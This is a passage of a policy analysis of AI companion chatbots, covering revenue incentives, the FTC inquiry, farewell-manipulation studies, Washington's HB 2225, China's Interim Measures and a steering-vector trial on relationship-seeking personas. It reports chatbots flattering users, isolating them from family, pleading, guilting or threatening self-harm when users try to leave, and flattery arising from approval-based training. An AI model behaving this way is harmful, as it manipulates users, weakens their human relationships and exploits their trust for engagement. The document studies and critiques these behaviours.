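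If computing also costs one cent an hour, the advertising company loses no profit when usage falls, because it made none on those hours. The subscription company saves money on every hour its subscribers no longer use. An operator in Character.AI's position might even lose less money under a time limit, though it would have less usage to show potential investors and advertisers.

### Flattery and bonding as by-products of training

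The pursuit of revenue can also make a chatbot clingy without anyone intending it. Training on people's preferred replies favours warmth and agreement, and product testing can add to the effect. An operator might show half its users one version of a chatbot and the rest another, keep whichever brings more people back the following week, and repeat the test with new versions. If asking about users' feelings brings them back, that behaviour stays, and a guilt-inducing reply to a goodbye might stay for the same reason. A version that persuaded users to spend the evening with friends would probably lose. After many rounds, the chatbot may be very good at forming bonds with users, even though each employee meant only to improve the product.

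In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the model had become too flattering. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

Flattery can damage offline relationships directly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, in which AI models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A single conversation with a flattering AI left people more convinced that they were right in a conflict, and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering AI more and wanted to use it again. Someone who has quarrelled with their sister may therefore put off apologising because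 the chatbot agreed with them, and go back to it for company. The experiment measured willingness after a conversation, so it does not show that people stay estranged for longer.

A duty that applied only to deliberate manipulation would miss flattery that nobody intended. SB 1119, as it stood in July 2026, included unintended flattery by defining sycophancy as validating a user's wishes "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". The bill prohibited only excessive sycophancy, meaning enough to impair a child's autonomy or choices. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the definition subjective and asked for a list of specific prohibited conduct instead. Such a list would be easier to follow, but training could produce new forms of flattery not on it. An operator's own test results could make the bill's broader definition less subjective, because they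 record which changes to the companion brought users back.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general asked AI companies to separate revenue optimisation from decisions about model safety, and to judge staff on safety outcomes as well as growth. These changes would help when managers approve a new version. But if the model had already learned from users' approval, the training signals would have to change too.

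### What the Federal Trade Commission asked

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they run their companion chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *FTC opens inquiry into AI chatbots and their impact on children* lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies without pursuing a specific enforcement case. It emphasised protecting children and teenagers when it announced the inquiry, but many of its questions concern money.

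The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* covers any generative AI product that can simulate human-like communication, including general-purpose chatbots. Companies had to describe every way they made money or planned to, including subscriptions, advertising, in-app purchases and the use or sale of user data. They also had to disclose any link they had drawn between revenue and measures of engagement. The FTC also asked for monthly revenue by source and age group, which would show how much each company earned from minors.

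The FTC also asked about efforts to increase use. Companies had to hand over plans to make chats longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors, and identify features likely to have that effect. They had to report the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles of minutes per day. These figures would show how much time the heaviest users spend, which Character.AI's average does not. The FTC also requested the number of total and new subscribers for each month, from which its staff can calculate cancellations.

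The FTC asked companies which safety measures they had considered and rejected, and why. This is perhaps its most useful question for anyone designing a duty. The FTC's definition of safety measures includes time limits and parental controls. The agency also requested research on harm and on engagement, including experiments that compare versions of a product. The answers could show whether a company rejected a safeguard because it reduced use.

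The companies had 45 days to respond. The FTC may report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, and by mid-October 2026 it appeared to have published no findings from the study. The agency has also opened a separate investigation of AI companies, which CBS News covered in September 2026 in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

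### Whether the market would correct the problem

Companies can reply that users will leave a product that harms them. Many users do leave, as the Character.AI survey and the Replika trial both showed, but they may have other reasons. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's interviews deleted her app after a break-up because her life had improved. Friends and partners who lose time with a user also can't cancel the user's subscription.

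The most attached users have sometimes pushed companies to keep the bond strong. Claypool describes protests after Replika removed intimate role-play, after Character.AI added safeguards, and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model. Replika later restored erotic role-play for some users, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. A Harvard Business School study compared reactions to Replika's change with mourning a partner. This distress is a good reason to make such changes gradually, but the protests also show that customer pressure can favour a stronger bond over a safer one.

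A second reply is that users' trust is worth more to a company than the time they spend on its product. Character.AI's collapse gives this some support, since the company failed despite receiving two hours of attention a day. Its *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) refers to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators deterred investors. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* adds that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property. But computing costs exceeded revenue anyway, so lost trust cannot be the whole explanation. Much of the damage also came through courts and regulators, which suggests that distrust harms a company most when they can act on it.

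The argument is more convincing for general-purpose chatbots. An employer buying an office assistant has good reason to avoid a supplier accused of harming children, and emotional support makes up only a small share of these products' use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that ChatGPT should act like a friend only if the user wants it to, "not because we are usage-maxxing". OpenAI can maintain that position more easily while most of its revenue comes from subscriptions than it could if most came from advertising.

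The third reply concerns cost. The American Innovators Network, a start-up trade group, told California legislators that annual risk assessments and independent audits would burden small companies disproportionately. TechNet, another trade group, objected that operators were still building systems to comply with SB 243 and would now face overlapping rules on reminders and crisis protocols.

The market's size supports the start-ups' point. Claypool cites estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures that 337 companion apps worldwide earn revenue, with a total of just over $120 million for 2025. That averages about $356,000 per app, and most apps probably earn less because a few popular ones take a large share. If an audit cost $100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would take 28% of the average app's revenue but less than 0.2% of Character.AI's at its August 2026 rate.

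This is a strong objection to a uniform audit requirement, but a weak one to a ban on apps telling users to avoid their friends. Complying with the ban takes some testing, but a small company can test on a smaller scale. Exempting new companies altogether would leave a large gap, since more than a third of those 337 apps came out in 2025. A legislator could instead apply the conduct rules to every company and require external audits only for those with more than a certain number of users.

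### When someone else pays

An operator can also earn money from an organisation that wants users to be less lonely. In 2022 New York State's Office for the Aging began supplying older residents with ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot made by Intuition Robotics. Because the agency pays, the company does not need to sell advertising or charge lonely users for affection, and its revenue depends on whether the agency renews the contract.

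In 2023 the agency announced a 95% reduction in loneliness among users and said that users interacted with the device more than 30 times a day. The loneliness figure is weak evidence of an effect, because there was no comparison group and people who had received a free device may have wanted to be positive about it. The usage figure shows how engagement can return as a goal even when nobody sells advertising, because an agency that treats frequent use as proof of success gives the supplier a reason to increase it.

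A public agency that buys companions could also be motivated by a staff shortage and use them to replace visits from care workers, which would reduce the human contact that the programme was meant to supplement. Isolated older people may still benefit, as the UBC researchers suggested. An agency could test this by offering the device to randomly chosen applicants first and comparing them with those still waiting.

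Health services and insurers are other possible payers. Replika's executives and investors considered turning it into a mental health app after internal research showed that heavy users often had serious physical or mental health problems. They decided against it, and the founder, Eugenia Kuyda, cited the "health and PR risks" of serving people in crisis. A payer that wanted to protect offline relationships could make part of the fee depend on how often users see or speak to other people, and none of it on how often they use the device. The supplier would then have a financial reason to encourage a user to phone their daughter, even if that ended the conversation with the robot.

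## Duties not to isolate users or obstruct their leaving

Most AI companion companies gain when users stay, and few have a customer like New York's Office for the Aging, which could pay them to connect users with other people. A chatbot can keep a user by making friends and family seem less worth talking to, or by making it awkward to leave. Washington State and China have adopted rules against this conduct. Washington's rules concern what a chatbot writes to minors, while China's also cover the company's aims and the damage to users' relationships.

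### How a chatbot can turn users away from other people

A chatbot can isolate someone without telling them to avoid anyone. In a message that Adam Raine's family quoted in its Senate testimony, ChatGPT claimed to know him better than his brother did, but also said "Your brother might love you" and ended with "Still your friend." Shi and colleagues describe how the chatbot gradually presented itself as his truest confidant over months of conversations.

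The message suggests that only the chatbot, not his brother, knows the real Adam, which gives Adam less reason to confide in his brother. It does not insult the brother or ask for secrecy, so software that searched for insults or commands would miss it. A reviewer who had not seen the earlier conversations might think it kind.

Milder versions appear in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, September 2026), a study based on interviews with 16 young adults about their romances with AI companions. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. The 16 are probably the same people as in the researchers' paper on displacement, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

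When one woman's parents did not want her to go to a concert, her AI companion told her that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if other people did not understand. Another woman's companion objected when she mentioned her human boyfriend, so she began calling him "my boy best friend". When she travelled to see him, the app sent notifications asking why she was with a person instead, and adding, "I could be better."

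A sympathetic friend might well say the same thing about the concert. Such comments become a concern when a chatbot repeatedly contrasts other people's failings with its own constancy, which no person can match.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a friend. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three collections of chatbot conversations for 60 parting expressions, such as "goodbye" and "gtg". These expressions appeared in 23% of conversations in one collection and about 12% in the other two. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell. A farewell is useful to an operator that wants to keep users, because it signals that someone is about to leave and gives the chatbot a chance to reply first.

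The researchers then audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and say goodbye, 200 times per app. They judged 37.4% of the 1,000 replies from PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai to be manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so a companion can evidently respond to a goodbye without manipulation.

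The 37.4% figure is a share of replies to simulated users after very short conversations. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so the rates partly reflect how those characters behave. The audit does not show how often long-term users receive such replies.

To test whether the replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received, at random, either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones taken from the apps. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies, or in a plainer neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

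| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond: "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
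| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: the companion grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The audit also found a few replies that ignored the goodbye, which the experiment did not test.

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The paper reports up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye, but the ratio is so high mainly because people who received the neutral reply sent almost no further messages. The most effective tactic, the promise of one more thing, kept people for an extra 82 seconds. It worked by arousing curiosity, and in a further experiment it was equally effective after a five-minute conversation. The more forceful replies made people angry, and some wrote back to object.

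Much of the extra time came from people who were still trying to leave, and enjoyment did not explain it. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters, the person said again that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings.

Guilt did not explain it either, but that result is weak evidence about real companions. The participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might feel much guiltier. All the participants were adults, and the researchers did not measure contact with friends or family.

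The experiments therefore show that these replies obstruct leaving, but not that they damage offline relationships. An extra 82 seconds is a small part of an evening. The better argument for a ban is that the user has already decided to go and gains nothing from the delay. Companies would also lose little revenue from the shorter sessions. If advertising earns one cent per hour of use, as in the example of the two invented companies, 82 seconds is worth about a fiftieth of a cent. The replies might be worth more if they brought people back the next day, which the experiments did not test.

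Customers' reactions would lead companies to drop only some of these tactics. People who read the pleading or the arm-grabbing were much more inclined to quit the app, but the promise of one more thing did not significantly increase that inclination. In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. His own data suggest a slightly different problem, since participants rated the promise as more manipulative than the neutral reply but did not hold it against the company. In a summary for a talk with the same title as the paper, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive manipulative intent. Warning users about the tactic may therefore help a little.

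Karpas reports that most American bills on chatbots concentrate on a different kind of warning, reminding users that they are talking to an AI. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who studies manipulative chatbot design, says that nearly all users already know this and that knowing it does not change how they respond. For example, a user who knows that Jessie is software can still want to hear the "one more thing" it offers to tell them.

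### Ending the relationship altogether

Leaving a companion for good is harder than ending a conversation. Six of the 16 relationships that Chen and Hiniker studied had ended, and the accounts of those six show that a duty covering only farewells would be too narrow.

One woman decided to delete her companion app after an exam because she no longer needed the support. The companion's farewell made her second-guess the decision. When she logged in again several years later, for the study, it said it had missed her. Another woman wanted to break up with a companion that had become possessive and had told her to change her dress before a party. It begged her to stay and threatened to harm itself. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships.

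A user had created that companion, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. The operator runs the model and can stop any character from making threats when a user wants to leave, even if a user wrote the character and the operator could reasonably say it never asked for a possessive one.

Pressure can also start before a user mentions leaving. When a man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when he was busy or his life improved, and he ended up asking what was worrying it. Another participant's companion blocked her during arguments. She used up her free daily messages trying to win it back and then had to pay for more, so the quarrel directly produced revenue.

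Like the interviews on displacement, these accounts cannot show how common such behaviour is, and participants chose which parts of their chats to share. The accounts are more useful as a list of situations that a rule should cover. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully and match the intimacy the user shows instead of always trying to increase it.

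### Washington's list of techniques

Washington's House Bill 2225 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under section 4 of Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), an operator must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" if it knows that a user is under 18 or directs its chatbot at minors. The bill lists eight techniques, five of which concern isolation, leaving or coming back:

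- outputs "designed to promote isolation from family or friends", exclusive reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, or similar dependence
- encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete their account
- statements designed to discourage breaks or to suggest that the minor needs to return often
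- reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship.

The others are excessive praise, romantic bonds, and requests for gifts or purchases that the chatbot presents as necessary to the relationship.

The list covers the most blatant replies in the farewell study. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is simulated distress in response to a goodbye. The list would also cover the threat of self-harm during a break-up, if the user were a minor and the operator knew it. "You're leaving already?" is less clearly covered because it expresses more surprise than distress, though it might count as discouraging a break.

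The promise of one more thing is the tactic least certain to be covered, because it involves no simulated suffering. A regulator could argue that it discourages a break, or that the list, introduced by the word "including", gives only examples. But this was the most effective tactic in the experiment, and a ban on it should not depend on such an argument. A simpler clause would forbid the chatbot to prolong a conversation after the user has said they are leaving, except in an emergency.

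The clause on simulated distress also applies only once the user shows a wish to leave or cut down. The companion that expressed worry about being dropped was responding to a remark about studying, so if its user had been 16, the regulator would have had to rely on the clause about isolation and dependence instead.

The law requires an operator to take reasonable measures, so its chatbot can send a forbidden message without the operator breaking the law. A parent's screenshot would be enough to start an investigation, but the state would still have to show that the operator's precautions fell short. One precaution that a small company could afford, based on the farewell audit, is to send its own characters a few hundred goodbyes and read the replies. An operator that had never done this would find it hard to argue that its measures were reasonable.

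### China's Interim Measures

China's rules cover users of all ages. Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July and apply to services that simulate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction.

Xinhua's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) reproduces the fifth prohibition in Article 8, which forbids excessively catering to users and inducing emotional dependence or addiction, "损害用户真实人际关系" ("damaging users' real interpersonal relationships"). The first four prohibitions concern generating particular kinds of content, but the fifth does not mention content, so it could apply to a feature such as a reward for daily chats as well as to individual messages.

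The sentence may make damage to relationships a separate offence, or it may prohibit flattery and induced dependence only when they cause such damage. The Chinese punctuation favours the second, narrower reading, as does the Japanese translation of the Measures by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa (2026). Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) instead lists flattery, induced dependence and damage to relationships as three items. On the narrower reading, an operator that made someone dependent without harming their relationships would not breach this clause.

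Article 10 prohibits operators from making it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. Operators must also be able to warn of excessive dependence and guide users on emotional boundaries. Article 19 requires them to provide an easy way to leave. When a user asks to stop, by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, the operator must end the service promptly and may not obstruct the user by continuing the interaction.

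The Cyberspace Administration of China's consultation draft (2025), published on 27 December, differed on each of these points:

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | Bars services that damage social relationships | Bars excessive catering and induced dependence that damage users' real relationships |
| Aims | Replacing social interaction may not be a "design goal" | Replacing social interaction may not be a "service goal" |
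| Leaving | Applies to emotional companionship services | Applies to every covered service and names continued interaction as a form of obstruction |
| Dependence | Operators must assess users' emotions and degree of dependence | Operators must identify safety risks, and remind users who show signs of excessive dependence that they are talking to an AI |

On the narrower reading, the new wording prohibits damage to users' relationships only when the operator's conduct causes it, whereas the draft appeared to prohibit such damage whatever its cause. This makes the rule harder to enforce but fairer to operators, because they cannot prevent every friendship from fading.

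The change from "design goal" to "service goal" is easy to miss in English. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) still summarises the final rule as a ban on designing services to replace real social interaction. The Measures define neither term. A design goal suggests an aim the company sets before launch, while a service goal could include one it adopts later, for example when managers start rewarding staff for increases in late-night use.

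The exit rule improved the most. It covers a chatbot's promise of one more thing if the user stays more clearly than Washington's list does, because it depends on whether the chatbot keeps the conversation going, not on which emotion it simulates. De Freitas and colleagues detected farewells fairly accurately with a list of 60 expressions, and a language model should do better. This weakens any argument by an operator that "I'm going to head off now" is a remark and not a request to close the service.

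Stopping at once can occasionally be the wrong response, because a goodbye may be a sign that the user is in danger. Article 13 requires operators to step in when a user's life or health is at risk, and this duty is sensibly read as taking priority over the duty to stop. A law modeled on Article 19 should state this priority explicitly, since Article 19 does not.

### Outputs, purposes and effects

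These laws target three different things: what the chatbot writes, what the company is trying to achieve, and what happens to the user's relationships. A regulator needs different evidence for each.

To enforce a ban on an output, a regulator needs the message and a reason to think the ban covers it. Washington's clause on withholding information from parents comes close to requiring only this, but the state must also show that the operator failed to take reasonable measures. The clause on isolation is harder to enforce because it covers outputs "designed" to isolate. Since a language model composes each reply as it goes, an operator could say that nobody designed the sentence in question. A regulator could answer that the wording, the character's instructions and the training all show what such messages are for, but replacing "designed to promote" with "that promote" would be easier.

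Enforcing a ban on a purpose requires evidence from inside the company, such as targets, instructions to staff, product tests and the reasons for rejecting a safeguard. The Federal Trade Commission asked for much of this in its September 2025 order. Few companies will have recorded an aim of replacing users' friends, so a regulator would more often have to infer it, for example from a test in which managers saw that one version kept users from going out and released it for that reason.

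A purpose rule can cover a product even when each of its messages looks harmless on its own. Chen Zihan (2026), in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, an article in China's *Legal Daily*, argues that individually acceptable messages can add up to emotional manipulation, so regulators must look at how the interaction works and what the service is for. The messages in the Raine conversations, for example, look worse together than they do separately. But a purpose rule is weak against clinginess that emerges from training without anyone intending it. A regulator could partly address this by holding a company responsible once it knows about the behaviour and keeps it.

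An effect on a user's relationships is the hardest thing to prove. Suppose a man sees less of his sister after six months with a companion. The regulator would have to show that the chatbot caused the change, rather than a new job or an old quarrel. Under the narrower reading of China's Article 8, it would also have to link the change to flattery or induced dependence.

Randomised trials can establish effects across a group. Chen and Hiniker cite a trial by Jiang and colleagues, which found that for some people an AI companion took time and energy away from human relationships. Such a result could justify a rule or help show that a type of product is risky, but it could not show that a particular operator damaged a particular friendship.

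An operator also cannot easily tell whether it is complying with a rule about effects, because it cannot see its users' offline relationships. Asking about them or inferring them from conversations would mean collecting more intimate information from people who may already disclose too much. China's draft came close to requiring this with its provision that operators assess each user's emotions and dependence.

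Bans on outputs are therefore the most practical rules for individual cases, supported by a purpose rule where investigators can obtain company records. Evidence of effects is more useful for deciding which outputs and features to ban than for proving that an operator broke the law.

### Whether the terms are too vague

Operators can object that they cannot obey a rule against "excessive" praise or "inappropriate" dependence without knowing how much is too much. The objection also applies to China. In *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, a legal commentary published just before the Measures took effect, Zhang Ying (2026) asks how companies are supposed to implement the bans on inducing dependence and excessively catering to users. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told Xinhua that regulators still needed to work out detailed supervision and supporting standards.

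The objection is much stronger for some terms than for others. An operator can understand a ban on encouraging a child to keep secrets from parents, or on pleading with someone who has said goodbye. In the farewell audit, two people classified the replies separately and agreed almost completely, with scores between 0.91 and 1, where 1 is perfect agreement. They had developed the categories together from the same material, so outsiders would probably agree less often. Farewells are also easier to judge than isolation, because the user's goodbye makes the context clear.

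Some messages will remain hard to classify because they encourage both human contact and reliance on the chatbot. When one woman in Chen and Hiniker's study said she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that it might be good for her, then added, "But until then, you always have me." A regulator that treated this reply as isolating the user would push operators to make their chatbots cold or stop them from discussing relationships at all. It would be more sensible to look for a pattern across many conversations before acting on such messages.

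Even a fairly precise clause can prohibit too much. A chatbot that tells a 15-year-old "I'll miss you" at the end of a chat has arguably simulated loneliness in response to a goodbye, which Washington's list forbids. Banning that phrase would do little harm, because the neutral reply in the experiment, "Goodbye and take care", was friendly enough and didn't discourage people from leaving.

Regulators can reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of permitted and forbidden replies and adding to them as new tactics appear. Examples would be less useful for defining "inappropriate emotional dependence", since the same reply may help one user and harm another. That phrase is too vague to support a penalty on its own, but it could justify requiring an operator to test its product.

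### When keeping away from a relative is good advice

Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that her stepfather hits her and will be angry if she tells anyone. Good advice might be to stay out of his way, go to her aunt's house and not tell him that she has called a helpline. Taken literally, that advice encourages a minor to avoid a family member and withhold information from a parent.

Washington's list of forbidden techniques has no exception for abuse, but its wording could allow one. The list covers techniques that cause the chatbot "to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user", whereas advising an abused child to contact an aunt or a helpline directs her to other people. The phrase "parents or other trusted adults" also implies that the clause concerns adults the child can trust. China's final wording could allow such advice too, because honest safety advice neither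 flatters the user nor makes her dependent. The earlier Chinese draft had a broader ban on damaging social relationships, which could have prohibited advice to leave a violent husband.

A court would probably accept these arguments, but an operator may not want to rely on them. The easiest way to avoid risk is to have the chatbot tell every unhappy child to talk to their parents, which could be dangerous for this child. The same problem arises for a gay teenager who asks whether he has to come out to a hostile father. An express exception would remove the incentive to give bad advice.

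The exception needs a limit, because the chatbot has only the user's side of the story. A teenager who has just lost an argument about a curfew may call her mother abusive, and a flattering chatbot may agree. The chatbot can take her account seriously without deciding who is right, and suggest someone who can find out more, such as another relative, a school counsellor or a child-protection helpline. When a user reports a risk of harm, a workable exception would therefore let the chatbot advise avoiding a particular person or keeping something from them, as long as it also points the user to someone else who can help. A chatbot that told the girl to trust nobody else would still break the rule.

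## Limits on chatbots acting as friends or partners

A chatbot can speak well of a user's friends and let the user end a conversation without protest, yet still present itself as a best friend or girlfriend. Persona limits restrict this role by forbidding the chatbot from claiming to have feelings or a human life, engaging in romance with the user or saying they share a special bond. Some also restrict flattery and unprompted questions about the user's emotions.

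If a 15-year-old tells her AI companion that she has failed a maths test, it might reply that its heart sank, that it remembers failing one too, and that she is still the cleverest person it knows. Under a strict limit on acting as a friend, it could instead offer to go through the questions she got wrong. This would help with the maths but leave most of the comforting to other people, which is good for her only if she has someone to comfort her.

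Limits on a chatbot's persona make sense only if the persona itself causes harm, separate from any effect of the hours people spend with it. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best test of this so far, because it varied how strongly one chatbot sought a relationship while keeping the underlying model the same.

### How the researchers adjusted the persona

Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that outside researchers can inspect and alter. The model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a fixed set of numbers to add to those activations. They trained it on about 16,000 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it. Adding the vector makes the model warmer and more personal, and subtracting it makes the model more formal and detached.

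The scale from −1 to +1 is the number of copies of this vector the researchers added to the model. They added one copy at +1 and half a copy at +0.5, subtracted one at −1, and left the model unchanged at 0. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the chatbot steadily more relationship-seeking as the number rose, with little loss of coherence.

Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can talk a chatbot out of them. When the researchers simulated users asking the chatbot to change its manner, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

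In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a companion trial, 1,506 other adults had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later, for a total of 3,534 participants across both trials.

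### People liked the warm versions less over time but missed them more

The table compares the versions above 0 with those below 0. Except in the last two rows, the figures are points on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Difference made by a relationship-seeking persona |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
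| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The warm versions lost much of their early advantage because people tired of them and, at about the same rate, came to like the cold versions more. Participants also rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations had finished for the week, a measure of attachment that the researchers call separation distress. This distress rose during the month in every group, and faster with the warm versions, even as people felt less understood. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose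 access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this pattern using addiction research, which distinguishes liking something from wanting it. They classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting grew while their enjoyment shrank. This share was about four percentage points higher among people who had a warm version than among those who had a cold one. It was about nine points higher among people who discussed personal matters with a warm version than among those who discussed politics with a cold one. The label depends on the direction of the two trends, not their size, so it describes an early warning sign rather than a clinical condition.

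At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money, yet 44% chose to do it. People were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after a single session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned participants to the two trials.

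### Effects on health and other relationships

The warm persona had no discernible effect on health. The social health measure combined loneliness with a scale of people's ties to family and friends, so it is close to the outcome these duties are meant to protect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on this measure ran from −0.02 to +0.10 standard deviations, which is consistent with a small benefit but with almost no average harm.

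However, participants all talked for the same few minutes a day, whichever version they had. The trial therefore could not have detected one likely way warm companions could damage friendships, which is by keeping people chatting late into the night. It also could not have detected any extra benefit an isolated person might get from long conversations.

The topic mattered slightly more than the persona. Emotional health ended 0.06 standard deviations lower among people who discussed personal matters than among people who discussed politics. The politics group ended better off than the single-session group, while the personal group ended no worse off. The personal conversations may therefore have displaced something better for people rather than harmed them directly. Limits on personas would not prevent these conversations.

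Participants clearly noticed whether their chatbot remembered them, but memory did not make it more appealing or affect their health, and it moved them only three points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend. Warm versions without memory still gave users a stronger impression of being remembered than cold versions did. An operator that removed memory but kept the warm persona might therefore leave much of the apparent friendship intact.

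### What the trial implies for a rule

Attachment was strongest at a moderate dose, around +0.5, and weaker at +1, where the persona seems to have put some people off. The median model released in 2025 scored the equivalent of +0.28. A rule that removed only the most extreme behaviour, such as stories about a childhood, could therefore make an off-putting companion easier to grow attached to. To be confident of reducing attachment, a regulator would have to keep personas well below the moderate level.

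The trial cannot show which relationship-seeking behaviour to restrict, because the steering vector changed every kind at once. Lawmakers have to specify each kind separately, and a ban on chatbots claiming to have feelings might remove most of the effect or hardly any of it.

A less relationship-seeking chatbot makes a worse first impression, but by the twentieth session the difference in how engaging people find it is small. An operator that adopted one would probably lose more new users than established ones. If it acted alone, it might lose them to a competitor with a warmer chatbot, but a rule covering every operator would remove that disadvantage.

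### Warmth and flattery

When Kirk and colleagues used a vector to make the model warmer, it also became more sycophantic. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% with 1.5 copies of the vector subtracted to 89% with 1.5 copies added. They cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to be warm and empathetic also made them more sycophantic and less reliable. A company that tries to make its companion kinder may therefore end up with one that agrees too much.

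Legislators can limit flattery in chatbots without limiting warmth. A good friend can be affectionate and still tell someone that they owe their sister an apology, and an operator could train a chatbot to do the same. The case for limiting flattery is stronger than the case for limiting warmth, because Kirk and colleagues found no damage from a warm persona comparable to what Cheng and colleagues found from flattery.

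### Whether agreeable companions make people less tolerant

Friendship takes patience, because friends get tired, forget birthdays and take the other side in arguments. An AI companion that always agrees doesn't require that patience, and someone who spends every evening with one might find people more irritating, though no study has tested this directly.

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, offer a way to examine such a worry. They place a trait of the companion between its possible causes and its possible harms, and treat every link as a hypothesis for researchers to test. The causes include commercial incentives and training towards the wrong goal, such as engagement. One of the harms is a decline in the depth, mutuality or meaning of a person's bonds with other people. For agreeableness, the links would run as follows:

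1. **Training on users' approval makes a companion agree too readily.** This has good support, including OpenAI's own account of its withdrawn GPT-4o update.
2. **Regular users come to expect the same from people.** This is a hypothesis. The main support is a few interviews, such as the one with the student who had become used to constant validation.
3. **Users then quarrel more, apologise less or withdraw.** This is also a hypothesis, since Cheng and colleagues did not follow people over time.

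The trial by Kirk and colleagues is weak evidence against the whole sequence. Its warm versions were probably more agreeable too, and four weeks with them did not reduce social health. But the researchers did not ask how participants handled disagreements. A better test would assign each person to one of two equally warm companions, only one of which disagreed when there was reason to, and later ask the participants' friends and partners what had changed.

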